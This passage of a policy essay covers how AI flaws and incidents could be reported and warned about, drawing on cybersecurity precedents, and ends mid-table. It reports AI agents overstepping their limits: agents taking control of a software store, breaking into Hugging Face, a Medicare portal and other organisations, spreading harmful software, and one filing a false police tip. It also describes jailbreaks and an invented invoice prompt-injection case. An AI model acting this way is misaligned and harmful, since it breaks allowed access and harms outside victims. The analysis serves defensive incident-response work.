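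The site then produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can send to dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once. Reports sent to CERT/CC go into VINCE, where CERT/CC's experts and the AI response team review them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. FLARE-AI keeps no copy, so it has no central store of unfixed flaws that could be stolen.

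Testing so far has focused on design. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Security researchers also used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and the team clarified confusing terms and added "unknown" options. This is a good way to improve a form, but the team has yet to measure whether more people report flaws or whether anyone fixes them sooner. People from several of the organisations that receive the reports helped build the site, so they are more likely to use it, but independent evaluation would be useful for the same reason.

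### Routing reports by tag

A more ambitious proposal is an AI disclosure coordination centre, which would tag each report it receives by model and type of flaw, then use the tags to route it to the right people. FLARE-AI already does the routing. If a reporter tags a model, the site adds the model's developer and the relevant agencies and databases to the list of recipients.

Tags work only if the reporter knows which ones to use. A student who jailbreaks one chatbot may tag only that chatbot and never try the same jailbreak on others. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the institute's AI team, told Carnegie Mellon University that reporters do not usually look across all the companies that might share a weakness, and that her colleagues would. Routing therefore needs an analyst, like the one who traced the login component.

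Sending a report to many places also means nobody is in charge of the embargo. Some recipients publish reports and others keep them private, so someone who reports a flaw to both the developer and a public database could reveal it before the developer has acted. A coordination centre could set one publication date for everyone. It would need to keep copies of reports to notice that five people had found the same jailbreak, and those copies would make it a tempting target for attackers, a risk that FLARE-AI avoids.

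Manion doubted that a single global coordinator could handle nearly every case with many parties, even for ordinary software. He preferred a loose network of coordinators with common practices. Such a network seems right for AI too, if one coordinator leads each case.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this work. The agenda is based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society. It ranks sharing information and incidents second in importance among priorities for AI security, and response playbooks suited to AI supply chains third in cost-effectiveness. Some contributors work for companies that sell services the paper recommends, but it does not list sharing or playbooks among those services.

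### One flaw in many models

Suppose a jailbreak works on five companies' models, and hundreds of products use each model. Each developer has to find its own fix, since a change that works on one model may do nothing for another, and the companies that make the products depend on their developer to do so. Meltdown and Spectre also required separate fixes from several suppliers and left other companies dependent on them, and Manion thought this combination made coordination harder.

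AI has an advantage here because fixing a model on its developer's servers can protect every product that uses it at once, except products still running an older version. The five developers therefore need the full jailbreak immediately, while companies that run downloaded models need a filter they can add. Hundreds of product makers could not keep the jailbreak secret, so it would be sensible to tell the developers privately first, then tell everyone else shortly afterwards without including the working text.

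### No fixed version

A CVE record for ordinary software usually lists the affected versions, so a hospital can check whether its own copy is one of them. But a developer may change a hosted AI model without giving the public a new version number. If the person who reported a flaw tries it again and the model refuses, they cannot tell whether the developer fixed the flaw or the refusal happened by chance, because the same prompt can produce different answers.

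The 45-day deadline also suits AI jailbreaks poorly. A developer can often block a particular phrase within hours, but retraining a model to resist the whole family of tricks might take more than 45 days or never fully succeed. Publishing an exact jailbreak after 45 days would give a working method to people with no technical skill. An AI note should probably have two dates, one by which developers block the known trick and another by which they report how often variations still work. Reporters could help by recording the time of each attempt and how many failed, and developers could help by publishing the date they changed the model.

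### No common severity scale

Longpre and colleagues compared forms that classified harms in incompatible ways. Experts also told them that a flaw's harm to one person and its harm to society need separate assessments. It is hard, for example, to rate a chatbot that gives one user dangerous medical advice on the same scale as one that slightly misleads millions of voters.

SSVC would need changes to settle this. An analyst ranking a jailbreak would have to judge how much value an attacker gains each time. The same model could run a homework helper, where the gain might be nothing, and an agent with access to a company's bank account, where it might be very large. The question makes even less sense when there is no attacker. Under CERT/CC's table, the visa applications case would be easy to decline because it is already public and involves one supplier. An AI centre would need to ask what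 the model had permission to do, whether it went past a limit, and whether other models do the same.

### Too many flaws

AI tools can now find software flaws faster than people can check them, which is why the US government set up Gold Eagle. People can use similar tools to search for weaknesses in AI models. If one tool produced 1,000 plausible reports in a week, and an analyst needed two hours to check each, the centre would need 50 analysts for that week's reports. The centre could reasonably ask for a recording of the failure and the exact steps to reproduce it, reject reports without them, and have software repeat the steps before anyone reads the remaining reports.

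Speed also weakens the case for long embargoes, because attackers can use the same tools. If an attacker has a 0.1% chance each day of independently finding an embargoed flaw, the chance over 45 days is about 4%. If AI tools raise the daily chance to 1%, it becomes 36% over 45 days and 84% over a six-month embargo like the one for Meltdown and Spectre. These daily chances are invented, but a centre could estimate the real ones by counting how often two people report the same flaw before it is public. A shorter embargo would make sense where duplicate reports are common, provided the companies can produce a working fix in time.

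## Sending warnings that people act on

A shorter embargo helps only if people install the fix once they hear about it. In May 2017 an attack disrupted a third of the hospital organisations in England's National Health Service (NHS), even though the NHS had known about a free fix for eight weeks.

### The WannaCry alerts

The WannaCry ransomware hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries on 12 May 2017. It spread from one machine to the next by itself, using a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files. Microsoft had released a fix in March. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, had sent e-mail alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking hospitals to install it.

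The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, found in its *Investigation* (2017) that the WannaCry attack affected at least 80 of England's 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and ambulances. WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 trusts, and another 46 reported disruption. It also infected 603 other NHS bodies, including 595 GP practices. Five trusts diverted ambulances. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that 19,494 were cancelled in total. The damage would have been worse if a security researcher had not triggered a kill-switch on the evening of the attack, which stopped WannaCry from locking more devices.

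Before the attack, the Department of Health had no formal way to find out whether trusts had followed the alerts, so nobody checked. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts that volunteered, and none had passed, but it had no power to make them fix anything. NHS Digital's review concluded that trusts with fairly mature security mostly followed its advice, while the vulnerable ones did not.

NHS Digital issued 39 alerts between March and May, or about three a week. A small IT team could hardly have treated all of them as urgent, though the audit office does not blame the number of alerts.

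Some trusts could not follow the alerts. About 5% of NHS equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft no longer released fixes, and some MRI scanners had XP built in, so only their suppliers could update them. But trusts could have isolated these machines, and most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which a fix was available.

Communication also broke down during the attack. Many trusts could not receive e-mail because WannaCry had infected them or they had shut down their systems as a precaution, so staff resorted to WhatsApp. Some of the 46 uninfected trusts had switched off their systems because central advice did not come early enough.

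That evening, officials asked every trust to confirm by midnight that it had installed the fix or dealt with the infection. If they had asked in April, NHS Digital would have known which trusts to telephone.

### A short list with deadlines

CISA tried to solve these problems for American federal agencies with its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, started in November 2021. More than 25,000 new vulnerabilities appeared in 2022, but attackers never use most of them, as Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley explain in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*. The catalogue is a short list of the ones that attackers do use. According to Industrial Cyber's *CISA issues binding operational directive for federal agencies to review networks*, a vulnerability needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy to be included.

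Civilian federal agencies had to fix listed flaws by a deadline. ITPro's *CISA gives civilian agencies two weeks to patch recent security exploits* reports that they initially had two weeks for flaws given ID numbers in 2021 and six months for older ones. They also had to report their progress, although SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that CISA did not penalise late agencies.

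The security company Bitsight found that federal agencies were 63% more likely than other organisations to fix a listed flaw by the deadline, according to The Record. About 40% of the others met the deadline, which implies about 65% of the agencies did. Everyone can read the same list, so the order to federal agencies probably accounts for much of the difference, though they differ from private companies in other ways. Federal agencies also cut the number of listed flaws exposed for 45 days or more by 72%, according to CISA figures reported by SecurityWeek. State and local governments that used CISA's free scanning but had no binding deadline cut theirs by 31%, according to CISA.

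CISA also says that organisations fix the flaws listed in its catalogue 3.5 times faster than other flaws. This is weaker evidence, because the catalogue contains only flaws that are under attack and have a remedy, and organisations would probably fix those sooner anyway.

Organisations fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon's annual breach report, quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Warnings can also come too late. *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, by the security company Qualys, reports that attackers were using half of the 52 prominent flaws it tracked before anyone had disclosed them. Qualys sells tools for this problem, and the share may be lower for ordinary flaws.

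In June 2026 CISA replaced the 2021 order, partly because AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attack. The new order ranks a flaw by four questions:

- Can people reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- How much control would the attacker gain?

Agencies have three days to deal with the worst flaws. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* describes these as flaws that meet all four criteria, while Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that meeting three is enough. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that an agency that cannot fix a system in time can disable it or take it off the internet. Agencies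 must also check whether an attacker got in before the fix, because fixing a flaw does not generally remove an intruder.

The order also tells agencies what they can leave until later. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days, and about 60% could wait for the next upgrade. This is sensible, but agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines, so there are no results yet. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can fix flaws within three days. In TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs*, analysts said that smaller organisations would struggle, much as the vulnerable trusts did.

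### Calling the next victim

CISA sends each pre-ransomware notice to a single organisation. After breaking into a network, gangs usually need hours or days before they steal or lock its data, according to Security Affairs. Researchers, infrastructure providers and security companies sometimes spot the break-in during that time and tell CISA, which contacts the victim.

CISA's *JCDC Cultivates Pre-Ransomware Notification Capability* (2023) reports that the agency had warned more than 60 organisations of ransomware attacks by March 2023. Many of them stopped the attack before losing data, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Gets Proactive With New Pre-Ransomware Alerts*. CISA sent more than 1,200 notices in 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024. DeGrazia's *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* gives a later total of over 4,300 notices, "potentially preventing" an estimated $9 billion in damage.

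That averages about $2.1 million per notice, including any that the recipient ignored. If only half the notices worked, each successful one must have saved about $4.2 million on average. CISA's summary puts the savings at "hundreds of millions to billions" of dollars without explaining the range, which is too wide to be very useful.

The count of successes is also doubtful. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA sent notices to more than 150 American healthcare organisations in 2023. CISA claims that early alerts prevented encryption in at least 154 healthcare organisations that year. If these are the same organisations, either nearly every notice worked or CISA counted notices as successes. CISA could check by searching the gangs' online lists of victims for the organisations it warned.

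Still, the notices probably work better than a general alert, because the recipient knows the warning is about its own network and that it has only hours to respond.

### What to put in a warning

A useful warning answers five questions:

1. Who is affected, described precisely enough for everyone else to stop reading?
2. How can recipients tell whether it has already happened to them?
3. What should they do, including those who cannot install the fix?
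4. By when?
5. How sure is the sender?

A catalogue entry covers most of this. It identifies the flaw, the remedy and the date, and a flaw is listed only if there is reliable evidence of attacks. The 2026 order adds the check for intruders. WannaCry suggests that the sender should also ask for a reply.

Recipients of AI warnings differ greatly in what they can do. No AI warning centre has a track record, so the entries below are judgements.

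| Recipient | When to warn them | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Other developers | Their models may fail in the same way | Search their logs, tighten filters, suspend the model or cut off its tools |
| Cloud hosts | A thief or a stray agent is using rented servers | Revoke the access keys, freeze the account, save the logs |
| Critical infrastructure operators | Attackers or agents are reaching systems like theirs | Patch exposed systems and disconnect those they cannot patch |
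| Health agencies | A model has given someone real help with a dangerous germ | Ask hospitals and laboratories to look for unusual cases |
| The public | A product is leaking data, or criminals have a new kind of scam | Stop using the product, change passwords, ring the bank on a known number |

One warning may need several versions, each with its own Traffic Light Protocol label to limit how far it travels.

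A company can act on a warning about a model only if it knows which of its products use that model. The NHS had a similar problem in 2017, when central bodies had little information about trusts' equipment and investigators had to collect it site by site.

AI developers also have less reason to act than hospitals did. A trust that installed the Windows fix protected its own patients, but a developer that suspends a model loses sales at once, and much of the benefit may go to other people whose websites its agents would have misused. Voluntary warnings may therefore be a poor way to get models suspended, which is the most expensive step.

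Governments could use their buying power to get companies to act on warnings. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making new rules on handling vulnerabilities mandatory by 7 December 2026 to match CISA's order (FedRAMP, 2026). A similar rule could require AI companies that sell to the government to act on a centre's most serious warnings within three days.

### When the weights are public

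Suspending a model does little good once people have downloaded its weights. The developer can still publish a safer version, websites can remove the old one, and cloud companies can refuse to run it. Businesses that use the model can add a filter. These steps don't stop a criminal from running a copy on his own computer.

The centre then has to concentrate on the people an attacker might target. If the model is good at breaking into a certain kind of router, the owners of those routers need to patch or disconnect them, just as NHS trusts could have isolated their Windows XP machines. If it can help make a pathogen, health agencies need to know what to look for. The warning should describe the attack but leave out how to get the model to help with it, because a jailbreak will keep working on any saved copy of the model.

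### A sample warning

This warning is invented. The case, the figures and the dates are not real.

> INVENTED EXAMPLE. TLP:GREEN  
> Who is affected: Companies whose AI agents can read e-mail and make payments.  
> What happened: Hidden text in an invoice caused one company's agent to send $48,000 to a thief.  
> How to check: Search payments since 1 March for bank details that came only from an attachment.  
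> What to do: Turn off your agents' payment access by 18:00 today. If you can't, have a person approve every payment.  
> How sure we are: The trick works on one model. We think there is a one-in-five chance that it works on others.  
> Please reply by noon tomorrow, even if you find nothing.

### False alarms and silence

One chance in five means the warning will probably be wrong. Suppose the centre sends it to 200 companies and 120 of them act. Turning off payments costs each of them $5,000 in staff time. If the trick works on other models, a company that does nothing loses $50,000 on average.

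If 120 companies each spend $5,000 acting on a warning, they spend $600,000 in total. If acting saves each company $50,000 when the threat is real, and there is a 20% chance that it is, they avoid an expected loss of $1.2 million, so the warning is worth sending. The break-even point is a 10% chance that the threat is real ($5,000 ÷ $50,000), however many companies act. By this reckoning, the centre should send warnings even if nearly nine in ten prove false.

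This leaves out the trust lost after a false alarm. Suppose one false alarm makes 20 of the 120 companies ignore the next five warnings, each of which is 90% likely to be right and has the same costs and losses. Each of the 20 would have gained an average of $40,000 per warning (0.9 × $50,000 − $5,000), so the false alarm would cost them $4 million in total.

| Chance that the threat is real | Gain from acting now | Expected cost of lost trust | Overall |
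|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | $3.6 million | −$3.6 million |
| 20% | $0.6 million | $3.2 million | −$2.6 million |
| 46% | $2.16 million | $2.16 million | $0 |
| 80% | $4.2 million | $0.8 million | +$3.4 million |

The break-even point rises from 10% to 46%, and the centre should not send the sample warning as written. This result depends heavily on the loss of 20 companies, an invented figure that a real centre could estimate from the replies it receives. It also assumes that silence does not reduce trust in the centre, which is unlikely if the thief robs 50 companies and they learn that the centre knew. Silence can also cause the same disruption as a false alarm, as when trusts without advice shut down their own systems.

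A centre that is only 20% sure can ask for less, such as a search of recent payments that might cost a company $200. Even if the search caught the problem only half the time, it would be worth doing whenever the chance of a real threat was above about 1%. Companies are less likely to resent a false alarm that took them ten minutes, especially if the centre had told them the odds. The centre could ask for the expensive step only if a company's search found something.

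## Linking national centres across borders

A centre can ask companies in its own country to search their payments, but a thief may be using a server abroad, where the centre has no authority. AI agents can operate across borders just as easily. Australia has said that an agent from OpenAI, an American company, breached one of its government's health data portals, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. National cyber teams have handled foreign attacks for more than thirty years, mostly without a treaty or an international body that can give them orders.

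### What one team asks another to do

JPCERT/CC, Japan's national team, is a non-profit with no police powers. Suppose criminals copy a Japanese bank's login page onto a rented server in Brazil. JPCERT/CC sends the Brazilian national team the address of the fake page, a screenshot and the time it was found. An analyst there rings the hosting company, which takes the page down that afternoon. A week later the Brazilian team finds that a computer in Osaka is attacking a hospital in Recife, and JPCERT/CC helps in the same way. Each team can only ask companies to act, but its analysts speak the companies' language and have often dealt with them before.

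Teams also swap threat indicators, tell one another about victims they have spotted and share drafts of vulnerability notices. JPCERT/CC is the secretariat of APCERT, a group of Asia-Pacific teams formed in 2003, whose members practise together in a yearly drill. APCERT counts its members by "economy" instead of by country, which lets teams from China and Taiwan belong to the same group, an arrangement that foreign ministries would find much harder.

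### How a team gets into FIRST

The Brazilian analyst acts on a request from Japan partly because both teams belong to FIRST, the global forum of response teams. FIRST (2018) counted 387 teams in 83 countries. By January 2026 it had more than 820 in over 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). Teams join FIRST through one entry procedure, whereas the 145 states with a national team would need 10,440 agreements if each signed one with every other.

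A team applying to FIRST now needs two full members as sponsors, up from one in 1992, according to FIRST's *Guidelines for the Membership Application Process*. The team also assesses itself against a standard model of how well a team manages incidents. One sponsor then visits, and existing members can comment on the application. FIRST (2020) describes the visit as a check that the team will be an active member and will protect the information it receives. The sponsor can see whether the team encrypts its files but cannot tell whether a ministry will later demand them.

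Each team's representative is normally the manager who runs its incident response, so the people who meet at FIRST are those who handle emergencies. Membership is also cheap, at $2,000 a year plus $800 to apply, according to an undated FIRST flyer. At that rate, 820 teams would together pay about $1.6 million a year, less than CISA spends on two months of Automated Indicator Sharing.

TF-CSIRT, a mainly European community of teams, has a separate membership tier for organisations that do relevant work but don't qualify as response teams. These organisations apply by letter and must show that they are strategically important to the community, according to TF-CSIRT's *Membership opportunities*. A network of AI centres could admit developers this way.

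### The EU's two networks

The EU put cooperation into law in 2016, when the first NIS directive set up the CSIRTs network to link the national teams with the one that protects the EU's own institutions. Members exchange information about incidents, near-misses and vulnerabilities. NIS2 also requires a country to tell other affected countries about an incident without undue delay, which is why a company's 24-hour early warning has to say whether the incident could affect other countries. If the cloud company's German customers had lost access to their files, the Belgian authorities would have had to tell the German ones.

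A second network, EU-CyCLONe, connects the officials who manage national cyber emergencies. Member states launched it in 2020, and NIS2 gave it a legal basis. During a large attack, the CSIRTs network works out what the malicious software does, while EU-CyCLONe assesses which services are failing and advises ministers. This division seems sensible, because analysts studying the software should not also have to brief ministers. But most of EU-CyCLONe's publicly visible activity is exercises, so it is hard to say how well it would work in a real crisis.

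### Suspensions from FIRST

FIRST is registered in the United States, so it must follow American export controls. In September 2019 it suspended the Chinese equipment maker Huawei after the US government restricted what American organisations could share with the company. In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members.

Members had an obvious reason not to want Russian teams reading their discussions during the war. But criminals kept using servers in Russia, and a bank that found a fake copy of its website on one of them had lost one way to get it removed. Nobody seems to have measured how much excluding the Russian teams slowed responses.

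A network of AI centres would have to follow the sanctions laws of whichever country it registered in. Registering in a neutral country would help a little, although each member would still have to obey its own government.

### China's 48-hour rule

Some teams also worry about what their counterparts do with shared information, especially when a counterpart is part of an intelligence service, as Britain's is. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not attack one another's response teams or use their own teams to attack others. The norm is voluntary, and nobody can easily check whether a team follows it.

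A Chinese rule gave foreign teams a more specific reason for concern. Since 1 September 2021, it has required companies that supply network products in China to report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. It also bars people from sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's supplier.

If the company that made the faulty login component in the hospital example were Chinese, it would have to describe the flaw to its government within two days of hearing from CERT/CC. The hospitals might not learn of the flaw for another six weeks.

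The first well-known case came within months. In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that a huge number of programs use, and told the volunteers who maintain it, as coordinated disclosure recommends. In December the ministry suspended a cooperation arrangement with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not told it promptly. Other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that they should tell the state first.

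There is less evidence about what the government does with the reports. In 2022 Microsoft argued that the rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more previously unknown flaws, mainly because such attacks had increased after it took effect, but the increase could have had other causes. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traced how the reports travel between government bodies and found that they can reach the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. Hackers working for the state could therefore get access to the reports, but nobody appears to have publicly traced a particular attack to a particular report.

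China's national response team, CNCERT/CC, is one of the bodies that receive the reports. It also belongs to FIRST and APCERT, so foreign analysts contact it when they find a fake page on a Chinese server. They can still do this safely, because the criminals already know about their own page. Reporting an unfixed flaw to it is riskier, because that could reveal the flaw to someone who would exploit it.

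### The network of AI institutes

The closest AI equivalent to these networks is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes that test advanced models. It started in November 2024. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

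In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* explains that the members wanted to concentrate on rigorous, comparable ways of evaluating models.

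The network's four founding priorities were research, testing, guidance and inclusion, and did not include sharing incidents. Its new name describes a role even further from incident sharing. Yet two members already have relevant evidence. CAISI, the American member, receives voluntary reports of control incidents, and Britain's institute has seen agents take unauthorised actions in its own tests. The two could share this evidence privately, but other members have no established way to ask for such information or to receive a warning.

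### The OECD's common form

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. Only seven of its 29 items are compulsory. A short compulsory part, like FLARE-AI's, suits an international form because countries with small staffs can complete it and others can add detail.

The OECD's form is better suited to comparing countries than to urgent warnings. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard as one that plausibly could. The visa applications might count as neither, since they harmed hardly anyone. The framework gives a network a shared vocabulary, but adopting it is voluntary, and no central office collects the forms and sends out warnings.

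### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China tried to discuss AI emergencies at a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, but it went badly. The Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as theoretical and turned to export controls, according to attendees interviewed for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said that China tends to see American proposals to limit a technology as a trap. The two governments revived the idea of talks in 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both.

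The United States and China announced an incident channel at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI.

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, and the next is scheduled for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

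The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described the channel on 10 November as a direct way for the United States and China to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

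Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds for using it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first need to require its own companies to report incidents. The United States has no such federal rule, so an American official might learn of an incident from the news.

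Triolo's lower threshold seems better. If the channel is only for disasters, staff may not use it for years, and the first real alert would also be the first test. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue for regular contact before an emergency. Even a monthly test message would show whether anyone was reading the channel.

A political quarrel can shut down a channel even when the two sides meet regularly. The American and Chinese armed forces have had an agreement on maritime safety since 1998, under which officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that the meetings stopped in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed in April 2024. The two sides at least had an agreement to return to, whereas the AI channel has no published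 rules yet.

### What an AI network could copy

Direct contact between technical staff would be the easiest feature to copy. In a network of ten AI institutes, each could keep a short list of named people at the other nine who would answer an urgent message. The institutes could run a joint drill once a year, as APCERT's members do.

The institutes would not have to find foreign victims themselves. If an American developer discovered that its agent had misused an Australian portal, CAISI could ask CISA to call the Australian Cyber Security Centre, since both agencies belong to FIRST. The institutes could then discuss why the agent did it and whether other models do the same.

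Countries would help each other less evenly than they do in cybersecurity. Every country has infected computers that cause problems for others, but only a few have companies that build the most advanced models. Kenya, for example, would mostly receive warnings about AI agents developed abroad. It could still help in return, because the logs of a misused Kenyan website may show what an agent did after the developer's records stop.

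The institutes could also agree on a shared format. The OECD's compulsory items would be a reasonable start if the institutes added the model's version, the limit the agent broke and the type of failure. They could attach Traffic Light Protocol labels, which response teams already use across borders.

The response teams' low political profile would be much harder to copy. They formed their habits when few politicians cared about computer security, while presidents now announce AI agreements at summits. Leaders could approve an AI channel once and then leave routine messages to technicians. Given China's reporting rule, those messages should describe what an agent did and which systems it reached, and leave out working jailbreaks and unfixed flaws. CISA and CNCERT/CC could exchange such messages through their existing contacts while their governments negotiate the new channel.

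## Testing the cyber rules on the AI incidents of 2026

Contacts abroad are useful only if someone knows there is an incident to report. In four incidents between April and July 2026, AI agents broke into or misused other organisations' systems, and the agents' developers took between nine days and nearly four months to find out. Enough dates are public to work out where the delays occurred and who would have had to report under the cyber and AI rules.

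Here, a developer detects an incident when it learns that its agent affected someone outside the company. An earlier alarm does not count if staff did not connect it to that effect.

### Hugging Face

The fullest timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, and starts two months before the attack. In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes in an internal software store. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using the notes, as well as internet access that should not have been possible. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

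The store crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the store offline, blocked the route the agents had used, and on 6 July reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

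JFrog heard within a day because security teams have a routine for reporting software flaws. OpenAI had no equivalent routine for what its agents were doing. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the notes at the time, and that such behaviour does not always fit the usual safety or security categories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The independent review cannot settle the matter because, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out both alarms.

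Hugging Face found the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July another alarm went off inside OpenAI, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

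Hugging Face struggled even though it is a technology company with its own security team. The Record reports that the team tried to use advanced AI models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events from the attack, but the models' safety filters hindered the analysis.

### The Medicare portal

The second case involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages tabled in parliament. Before dawn on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government body, then got into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

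OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after looking back through billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it e-mailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

Services Australia had security analysts on duty around the clock, but the e-mail went to an address that takes security tips from the public. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and spent the following Monday and Tuesday confirming that the flaw was real. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the e-mail arrived. OpenAI had described the problem as a "security vulnerability", although its agent had already used the flaw.

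Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay: "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". He said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had found no evidence of access to patient records and that its models "took actions we did not intend". The quoted reply does not explain the four weeks between recording the incident and sending the e-mail.

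### Three organisations that noticed nothing

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By 24 July it had found, among 141,006 test runs, three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on Monday 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the break-ins, and it was still trying to contact the third.

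Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company whose test environment it was using. The models had internet access, but their instructions said they did not, so they treated real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic writes that checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the logs during the tests would have revealed the problem sooner. By September it had found a fourth incident. It now sets requirements for partners before they run unreleased models without safeguards, The Next Web reports.

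Anthropic calls this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The evidence is mixed, since one model stopped when it realised its target was real, but an older one carried on and reached several hundred rows of a company's data.

Another of the models published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the website hosting it took it down. One of the systems belonged to a security company, one of the three victims. Anthropic gave the hosting website the threat indicators, but its post does not mention any notice to the operators of the other 14 systems. An ISAC could have passed the indicators on to its members.

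### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one had a form for tips. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The White House says the company contacted the Super Intelligence Force on 9 October (The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*), but according to another account, it contacted officials a day earlier.

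A spam filter had caught the tip, so no detective saw it. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic says it had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. This makes the tip harder to classify than the visa applications, where the model was supposed to use a practice form. Any limit the model broke was the implicit one that an agent shouldn't lie to the police. Pennsylvania's law against false reports doesn't clearly fit either. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026) notes that the law applies to "a person" who knowingly gives false information.

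### Where the time went

The table measures each delay from the dates above. For the three organisations, it uses the earliest incident, which Anthropic dates only to April.

| Case | Event to detection | Detection to telling the victim | Detection to telling a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | No date given; public after 1 day |
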